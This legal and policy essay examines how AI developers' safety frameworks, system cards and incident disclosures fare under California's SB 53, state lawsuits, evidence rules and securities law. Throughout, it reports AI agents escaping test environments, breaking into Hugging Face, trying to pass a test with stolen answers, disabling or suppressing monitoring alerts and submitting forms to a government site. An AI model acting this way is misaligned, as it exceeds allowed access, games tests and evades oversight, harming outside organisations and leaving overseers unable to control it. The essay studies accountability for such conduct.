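In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, though OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for the High level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out that qualification on social media, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

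OpenAI already had a system that monitored its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the model's work only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. A note in the same section explained why the company thought it didn't need such a report. OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read to mean that a High cyber rating alone required these safeguards. According to the note, OpenAI had intended to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

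The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally. A High rating triggers them, OpenAI had given the model that rating, and the safeguards didn't appear to be in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group also questioned whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working independently. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that its tests and experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

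The list of safeguards supports the Midas Project, because it sets no condition beyond a High rating. But the rest of the framework gives OpenAI more support than its critics allow. The cybersecurity row cites only the combination of cyber capability and autonomy as a reason to fear that a model might escape OpenAI's controls. In a separate table, the row on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any category. This rule is most naturally read as covering models that have both long-range autonomy and a High rating. If a High rating were enough, models rated High in biology would need the report too, yet the biology row lists no misalignment safeguards.

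OpenAI has a weaker case that the model lacked autonomy. The company wrote in the card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card's evidence is also mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", while the outside security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, but when it couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the extra safeguards.

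Under SB 53, these facts could support two charges. The first is that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not fully answer this charge, and a court would have to decide what the framework required. The second is that OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance. The exception applies to this charge, and the note in the card would help OpenAI because the company had openly explained its reading. The same note could hurt OpenAI on the first charge, because the company conceded that its text could be read the way its critics read it.

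SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented the note as explaining what the framework had always meant, and on that view it had changed nothing. If every narrowing of a promise could count as a clarification, the 30-day rule would have little effect.

Officials gave no public ruling. A representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Readers can't infer anything about the merits from that reply, because the office would have given it whether or not it was investigating.

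The argument resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) noted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the agents had reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI was treating GPT‑5.6, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the condition missing in February now seemed to be met, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI had given its critics a more exact condition to check when it clarified its framework.

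Some experts went further and thought the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the framework, but saw room for dispute. One test for Critical is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. But a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. That second test doesn't depend on the severity of the flaws, although OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target well defended. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. By 19 August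 it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Who gains from ambiguity

SB 53 holds large developers to promises they write themselves. Suppose one developer promises to delay a release if its model helps novices in more than 20 of 100 trials, and another promises to delay if its model gives "substantial" help. Each then finds that its model helped in 30 of 100 trials, and releases it anyway. If the first developer publishes that result, anyone can prove the violation from its own documents. The attorney general could prove the second developer's violation only by persuading a judge that 30 in 100 is substantial, and could win at most $1 million for it.

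What a developer has promised in its safety framework also affects what it will want to put in its system card. A developer that has promised more has a strong reason to describe a result vaguely, while one that has promised very little can print an exact figure such as "30 of 100" with less risk. An unusually frank card may therefore come from a company whose framework commits it to very little. Officials who compare cards without reading the frameworks could mistake that frankness for greater responsibility.

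Gallagher describes two cases that show the difference. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it. SB 53 was not yet in force at the time.

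Google set a looser condition in its framework, promising new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A jump that large looks material, but the framework gives no number for "material", and Google could cite tests that outsiders hadn't seen.

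Developers have also begun to separate their legally binding promises from their voluntary ones. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying any binding safeguards to them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements. One passage in the new document states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", whereas the older framework describes tests before deployment and during development as something the company does. "May" could refer only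 to timing, but a regulator would find it harder to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise worded this way.

The separation changes how a regulator should read a gap in a safety report. In February Nolan described OpenAI's commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, but in July she called the framework voluntary. If SB 53's duty to comply now applies to the Governance Framework instead, a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone might not violate it. A misleading statement about the Preparedness Framework could still be illegal if the statement concerned how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

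These cases fit the idea that the law rewards vaguer promises, but they don't prove it. Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's own monitoring and takes the group's side. A company might also reasonably want one short document that follows the statute's list of topics and another that explains its thinking in full. Developers also weaken promises that no statute enforces. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its voluntary policy, which was to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Two explanations offered for the change don't depend on SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, attributed the change partly to the pressure that policy created to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed to competitors who were "blazing ahead".

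Without minimum standards for what a framework must promise, a developer that makes exact promises takes on a legal risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. Legislators could reduce that advantage by setting such standards. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball sees their absence as a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to know which standards would be best. Gallagher answers that expert bodies could write them under government supervision, as they do for company accounts.

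### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and an attack on an outside company may seem an obvious case for mandatory reporting.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. None of these three applies, because the breach injured nobody and the financial damage was limited.

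The remaining kind requires no injury. A model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena assessed each condition using what was public in July.

| Condition | For reporting | Against reporting |
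|---|---|---|
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, and nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide it |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was of hacking in a closed environment, not of attacks on a real company | The breach did happen during a test of hacking ability |
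| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents showed that they could carry out an attack on their own | Most improvements in a model raise its potential for harm, and this breach was far from mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

They considered the last condition the hardest to meet and concluded that the law arguably required no report. Pho reported that the state reached a similar view. One could argue the opposite, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, and the breach was exactly that kind of conduct, though on a much smaller scale. The test is whether an incident "demonstrates" a greater risk, even if it causes no catastrophic harm. Still, a developer could reasonably choose the narrower reading and not file.

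Officials often need a report to find out whether these conditions hold. In July, only OpenAI could know whether its agents had tried to conceal what they were doing. A developer must also explain why an incident qualifies, so to file this kind of report it must state in writing that its own model deceived it and demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. The report is exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass it to other agencies. That adds to the cost of disclosure, c, and gives a developer that fears litigation a strong reason to conclude that a doubtful case doesn't qualify.

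Even a mandatory report would have given the state very little information. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it should have recognized the risk from earlier incidents. OpenAI volunteered a summary and later a fuller report. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

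Under one proposal, developers would have to report any event that would change officials' understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been harmed. Agencies could demand details afterwards, and developers would have longer to report incidents that don't need an emergency response. This would probably produce more reports of minor events, but most would cost little to file.

OpenAI itself called for a stronger law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit that definition whether or not it involved deception or mass harm. But the quoted proposal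 concerns monitoring, which helps officials only if developers must also report the incidents they detect.

### Late and unspecific notices

No federal law fills this gap. CNA explained in September 2026 that American companies have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model if it has not yet caused concrete harm. A developer that discovers such behaviour in its own tests may therefore have no clear obligation to tell anyone outside the company. Other rules may apply if an incident exposes personal data or matters to a public company's investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive safety claims.

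In the autumn the White House took a firmer position when its working group on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Axios account, the report did not specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. A developer's lawyers would want to know which statute creates the duty, how soon a notice is due and what it must contain. Until they have answers, the statement mainly affects companies that need the government's goodwill. For those companies it may raise k considerably, because officials can withhold contracts or cooperation without first winning a case.

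The statement came as Anthropic was disclosing incidents of its own. Its October report confirmed several but did not name the outside systems involved. A State Department official then gave some of the missing details, saying Anthropic had told the department that a test model submitted visa applications through a public form on the department's website in May and again in August. The official said the department had not processed any of the applications and that its systems had not been compromised.

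Anthropic had given the affected department more information than it gave the public. This can be reasonable, since naming a system may draw attention to its weaknesses, and the organisation that runs it may want to decide what to reveal. But once the department had the information, Anthropic couldn't control how long the name stayed out of the news. The vague public account may also have made the incident look worse than it was. A reader who knew only that a model had interfered with an unnamed outside system could have imagined a break-in at a bank or a power company, when the model had filled in a form that anyone could use.

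The detail the official added still left out how long Anthropic took to notice the applications and how soon it told the department. About five months passed between the first application and the public report. An official can't tell from those dates whether the company was slow to detect the behaviour, slow to report it, or quick to report it privately but late in telling the public. A law that required both the date of discovery and the date of first notice would make this clear. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but the only date its reporting form requires is that of the incident itself.

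## How courts and state prosecutors use safety statements

Lawyers read safety reports for sentences that will help their side of a case. A plaintiff may quote a sentence as a promise the developer broke or an admission that it knew of a danger, while the developer may quote the same sentence as a warning it gave. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows how much of a case a state can build from a developer's own statements about itself.

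### One sentence, three uses

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "The model sometimes tries to leave its test environment, but our monitoring stops it." Months later, the model escapes during a test and damages another company's servers.

A plaintiff alleging deception would treat the sentence as a promise and compare it with the developer's logs, which show that nobody was monitoring the model that weekend. A private plaintiff usually also has to prove that it relied on the statement, which is hard for a company that never read the card.

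In a negligence claim, the sentence is an admission that the danger was foreseeable. A developer that wrote it can't easily claim that the escape was a surprise, because the developer had already seen the model try to get out and knew that monitoring was what stopped it. The sentence could also help a plaintiff argue in a product-liability claim that the product's design was unsafe or that its maker gave no adequate warning.

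The developer itself might quote the sentence as a warning. Suppose a customer runs the model without monitoring and loses its payroll records. The developer would answer that it had told customers in the card that the model needed monitoring. The customer could reply that the card described the problem as solved. The warning is almost useless against the company with the damaged servers, because that company never bought the model and had no chance to heed the warning.

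The rules of evidence favour the plaintiff here. American courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, but they make an exception for the opposing party's own statements. The plaintiff can therefore use the card to prove that the model tried to escape, while the developer would need logs or a witness, not just the card, to prove that its monitoring worked. The developer can still use the card to show that it gave a warning, because that depends only on what the developer wrote.

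### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office brought two claims against OpenAI in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed it. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, so it could succeed even if everything OpenAI published were true. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

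The deception claim rests on a contrast between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct. The table follows the state's own summary of both.

| What OpenAI assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
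| Its test environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | The environment was flawed and exploitable, and hundreds of agents got out |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections of its public models during training and experiments |

Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. Logs can show whether oversight was constant, and an escape is at least some evidence that an environment was not strong enough. "Appropriate" is much closer to puffery, because OpenAI could say that any level of protection was appropriate to the experiment. The exact wording will also matter, because a judge will look at OpenAI's original sentences rather than the state's summary of them. Describing an environment as "designed to contain" a model promises less than saying the model could not get out.

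The allegation about removed protections concerns a possible half-truth. A typical system card covers the filters and refusals in the version that customers use. Readers could easily assume that the developer's staff use a similarly protected model, but the internal version may have none of those protections. Testers have good reason to work without them, because they want to know what the model can do. The main barrier is then the environment around the model, which a card that covers only the filters doesn't describe.

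The state also cites a more specific promise, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report that links to the complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. The earlier dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex was partly about whether that framework bound OpenAI under SB 53. A deception claim avoids much of that argument, because even a voluntary policy can mislead people about what a company does.

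The complaint's caption cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. But the Unfair Competition Law has advantages over SB 53 for a prosecutor because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk, has no good-faith exception for misleading statements, and doesn't depend on whether the Hugging Face breach was a reportable incident.

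California's claim could also cost OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation it proves, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum for the two entities combined would be $5,000 if one misleading web page counted as one violation, and $5 billion if each of a million readers counted separately. Judges have wide discretion over the count and the amount, so neither extreme is likely. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over marketing for pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

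These are all still allegations. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the state's claims would fail even if the facts it alleges were true, or it can dispute those facts. No further step in court has been reported since the filing. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* (2026) reported that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November.

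### OpenAI's disclosures as evidence against it

The most widely quoted figure in the case came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The Vietnamese report *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026) puts the public count at 27. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had published about a third of the cases it knew of.

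The incidents OpenAI reported, at least 80 of them, may not be equally serious. An agent that briefly reaches a website it was not supposed to visit and one that breaks into another company could both count as a loss of control. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set, so outsiders can't sort the serious cases from the minor ones. Bonta's office has also described the incidents inconsistently. Its complaint refers to losses of control during testing, but its public statement on the suit called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as The Vanguard USA reported, which suggests 80 events of a similar kind. IBTimes UK points out that they are cases the company reported about itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

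OpenAI could have prevented this confusion by publishing a breakdown. For example, "We lost control 80 times, in 70 cases for less than a minute and without outside contact" would be a very different admission from the total alone. The real breakdown might have been worse than what people imagined, though. Without a breakdown, the number is a vague disclosure like those described earlier, except that here the vagueness helps OpenAI's opponents.

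The state uses several voluntary disclosures in the same way. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cited both in the suit, according to the Associated Press. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reported. This admission is unusually valuable to a plaintiff because it shows that people inside the company knew of a better precaution.

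Much of the argument is about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", which suggests that nobody could have planned for it. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. General warnings are weak evidence, since a company can foresee that some AI system will eventually carry out an attack without expecting its own to do so soon. Earlier incidents would be stronger evidence. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. When OpenAI learned of this will matter more than when it happened.

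OpenAI's explanation of the attack may also hurt the company. It called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI meant this as a lesson for the whole industry, but a prosecutor can read it as a concession that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

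Other states have used OpenAI's words to define what they are demanding. In a subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly as the event described in OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6". The date prevents OpenAI from changing the meaning of the subpoena by editing the page. Alabama also included any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model that month, so OpenAI can't limit its answer to the incident it chose to describe.

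### The dispute over the subpoena

Bonta's office served its investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The office had received the public material and redacted messages described earlier, and accuses OpenAI of "thwarting" the investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

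OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company has published the two reports on the attack and notified the affected organisations. In August it had promised to share its technical report with state attorneys general after completing its review, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026).

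Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI may have published a great deal without answering the state's questions. A company writing its own report decides where to begin, which incidents to include and how much detail to give each one, whereas a subpoena lets the investigator make those choices. If Bonta's staff asked for a dated list of every incident and received a long report about one of them, they would have learned a lot but still not have the list.

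Forty-seven days is also a short time to search a large company's files, and lawyers often dispute a subpoena's scope for months. But the state already had the total of more than 80 incidents. Somebody at OpenAI must have counted them, so a basic list probably existed.

### Florida, the eight states and the families

Most other lawsuits that use OpenAI's safety statements concern harm to ChatGPT's users. In these cases, unlike in the Hugging Face case, the victim or a parent might have seen the company's assurances.

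Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. Florida thus treats the page as a promise that proved false. The state also alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Any such warnings would show what the company knew, and suppressing them would help show deception.

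PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims in the suit, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. Pleading so many theories lets the state use a single safety statement both as a false promise and as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risks, and it can lose on one theory without losing the case. Later in June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026).

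On 14 October eight states filed suits over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also object that it presents itself as agreeable and compassionate, according to the Associated Press. That objection concerns misleading statements ChatGPT itself makes in conversation, so a careful system card is little defence against it. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

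Families have relied more on how OpenAI tested its models. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT‑4o into a week in order to launch before Google. Seven more suits, filed in November 2025 for four people who had died and three who had survived, make the same allegation. It comes largely from employees who spoke to the *Washington Post* in 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. The allegation is powerful in a negligence case because even jurors who don't understand the tests can see that a week is less than several months, but it doesn't show that longer testing would have found the problem.

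The Raines also used OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5 as evidence against its card for GPT‑4o. They argue that OpenAI had tested GPT‑4o's handling of self-harm mostly with single messages, although people hold long conversations with it. The GPT‑5 card, published in 2025, included harder tests with several turns, and the older model did worse on them. Those results are evidence that the earlier test was too easy. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said this after the death, so the statement alone doesn't prove that the company knew of the problem beforehand.

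OpenAI answered the Raines by citing the warning in its terms of use that users should not treat the chatbot's answers as their only source of truth. It attributed the death partly to misuse and said that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. It is doubtful that such terms can protect a company against a teenager's family, especially if the product made him ignore them.

### What judges have decided so far

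As of late 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether a general safety claim in a system card is puffery, or whether leaving out a dangerous-capability result is deceptive. The closest guidance comes from cases about other products and an early ruling about a chatbot.

In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber Technologies* (2015), taxi companies challenged Uber's claims to offer the safest rides on the road. Uber argued that the claims were puffery, but a federal judge in San Francisco disagreed. Uber had made them alongside details about its background checks and comparisons with taxis, so a reasonable customer could conclude that its rides were measurably safer. The judge did treat a vaguer slogan about putting people first as puffery. By this reasoning, a court could treat "safe" as a factual claim when it comes at the end of a 200-page system card full of test results, even if the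 same word might mean very little in an advertisement.

California law similarly treats leaving out a fact as potentially deceptive if the fact contradicts something the company said, or if the company had a duty to disclose it. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the company had given doctors and patients written material about its implants that mentioned some risks but left out serious long-term complications it knew about. Readers could reasonably take the list to be complete. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that lists the dangers it found but omits the worst one, though it would apply less easily to a developer that published no list.

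*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main early ruling on a chatbot. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes a chatbot app, and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the design-defect claims. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI, partly because the mother alleged that Google's own research had identified the technology's dangers before Character.AI's founders left Google. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google knew of the dangers, but it shows that allegations about internal safety research can help keep a second company in a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the evidence was tested at trial.

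### Which tests a developer must hand over

Lawyers for a developer may try to keep test results out of a case by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In the earlier example, where a model helped novices in 30 of 100 trials, an engineer may not have to reveal what he wrote to the company's lawyer about the result, but he would still have to say under oath how many trials succeeded. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't make the attached results privileged.

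A related rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Two data breach cases show the rule's limits. After a 2019 breach, lawyers for the bank Capital One commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators. After its own breach, the retailer Target set up two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and another to help its lawyers. In 2015, a court largely protected material from the second investigation.

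By that standard, routine safety tests would be hard to protect from disclosure. A developer runs them before every major release, often because its framework or a statute requires them, and would run them even if nobody ever sued. An investigation after an accident is more likely to qualify, if the developer keeps it separate from routine work. But restricting who sees the findings can harm safety. Sharing the Mandiant report widely counted against Capital One, yet a developer that has discovered how its agents escaped needs to tell many engineers quickly.

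Privilege may also explain part of OpenAI's caution towards the state. In 2004, a California appeals court held that the drug distributor McKesson had lost privilege over a report by giving it to federal investigators, even though they had agreed to keep it confidential. Private plaintiffs could then demand the report too. If OpenAI gave Bonta a lawyer's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, families and customers might later obtain it. That is a lawful reason to withhold the analysis, but it doesn't justify withholding a plain list of incidents, because the facts were never privileged.

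A developer also can't quote the favourable part of a privileged review and hide the rest. If OpenAI defended its testing by citing its lawyers' conclusions, the state could argue that the company had given up the right to keep that advice secret. Developers therefore have to decide early whether to use an internal review as a defence or keep it confidential.

### Repairs as evidence

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and adding controls on its agents. A plaintiff would want to argue that it should have done so in June. Federal and California courts restrict that argument because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger for fear of seeming to admit fault.

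Under the federal rule, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. California's rule covers negligence and other blameworthy conduct, but the state's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability for a defective product. Evidence of a new safeguard could therefore be excluded from a product-liability case in federal court but admitted in a California court. In either court, a plaintiff may use the improvement for other purposes, such as rebutting a developer's claim that a safer design was impossible.

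The protection covers only improvements made after the harm. If a developer adds a filter in May and an older version without it contributes to an injury in June, the filter came before the injury and isn't protected, so the plaintiff can ask why the older version was still in use. AI developers update their models frequently, so the parties will often dispute which change came before which injury.

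The rule also protects repairs better than explanations of what went wrong. Federal courts have often admitted the findings of post-accident investigations, because they treat finding a cause as different from fixing it. A developer that quietly strengthens its test environment gets the full benefit of the rule, but if it also publishes a report on why the old environment failed, so that others can avoid the same mistake, it may have created admissible evidence. OpenAI's improved tests of long conversations fall between a repair and an explanation, because better tests help prevent future harm but also measure how bad the earlier model was.

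### Does the suit punish candour?

Pusateri complained to CBS News that California seemed to be targeting only OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories have found. NPR noted that Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their own models broke into systems, and California's suit names neither company. But when the California Attorney General's Office announced its subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), it said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance.

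The state can point to reasons for starting with OpenAI, including an attack that lasted two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The count of 80 incidents is a weaker reason. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so the count isn't evidence that OpenAI was more careless than competitors that have published no comparable total. But OpenAI learned of its most serious incident from the victim, which suggests that its detection wasn't unusually good.

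To separate the effects of promising and disclosing, imagine four developers whose models cause the same accident. Only two had assured the public of constant oversight.

| | Promised constant oversight | Made no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full facts | Deception and unsafe conduct, with its own report as evidence | Unsafe conduct only, with its own report as evidence |
| Says nothing afterwards | Deception and unsafe conduct, if the facts come out | Unsafe conduct only, if the facts come out |

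The deception claim depends on the developer making the promise and failing to keep it. Publishing the facts afterwards makes every claim easier to prove, but it doesn't create the deception claim.

Silence would have done little to protect OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face already knew about it. California's deception claim over the attack is therefore mainly about the gap between OpenAI's assurances and its practice, while in the passages about the subpoena the state complains of concealment. The suit comes closest to penalising disclosure where it cites problems inside OpenAI's own systems, such as agents that disabled their monitoring. OpenAI volunteered these problems, which no outside victim could have reported. After reading the complaint, another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise their client to promise less about oversight before an accident, and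 to think carefully before publishing a failure that nobody outside has noticed.

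## How investors and securities law treat AI risk statements

When a developer sells shares to the public, its lawyers have reason to advise disclosing every danger they can think of, because investors who lose money can sue over one the company failed to mention. A developer may therefore describe a risk as well controlled in its system card and as a possible catastrophe in its prospectus.

### Omissions, half-truths and opinions

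American law doesn't make listed companies publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the company owned terminals that stored large amounts of high-sulphur fuel oil. An international rule was about to restrict that fuel, but Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its filings. When it later reported falling demand for storage, its shares lost about 41 per cent. Investors argued that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules had required a warning.

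The Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud provision, even if the company had a duty to disclose. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

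A prospectus for new shares falls under a stricter law, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that SEC rules required it to disclose, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences. Its directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, so they too want the document to cover every risk. The legal protection for predictions that Congress created in 1995 doesn't cover a company's first public offering, but courts may still excuse a failed prediction if specific warnings came with it.

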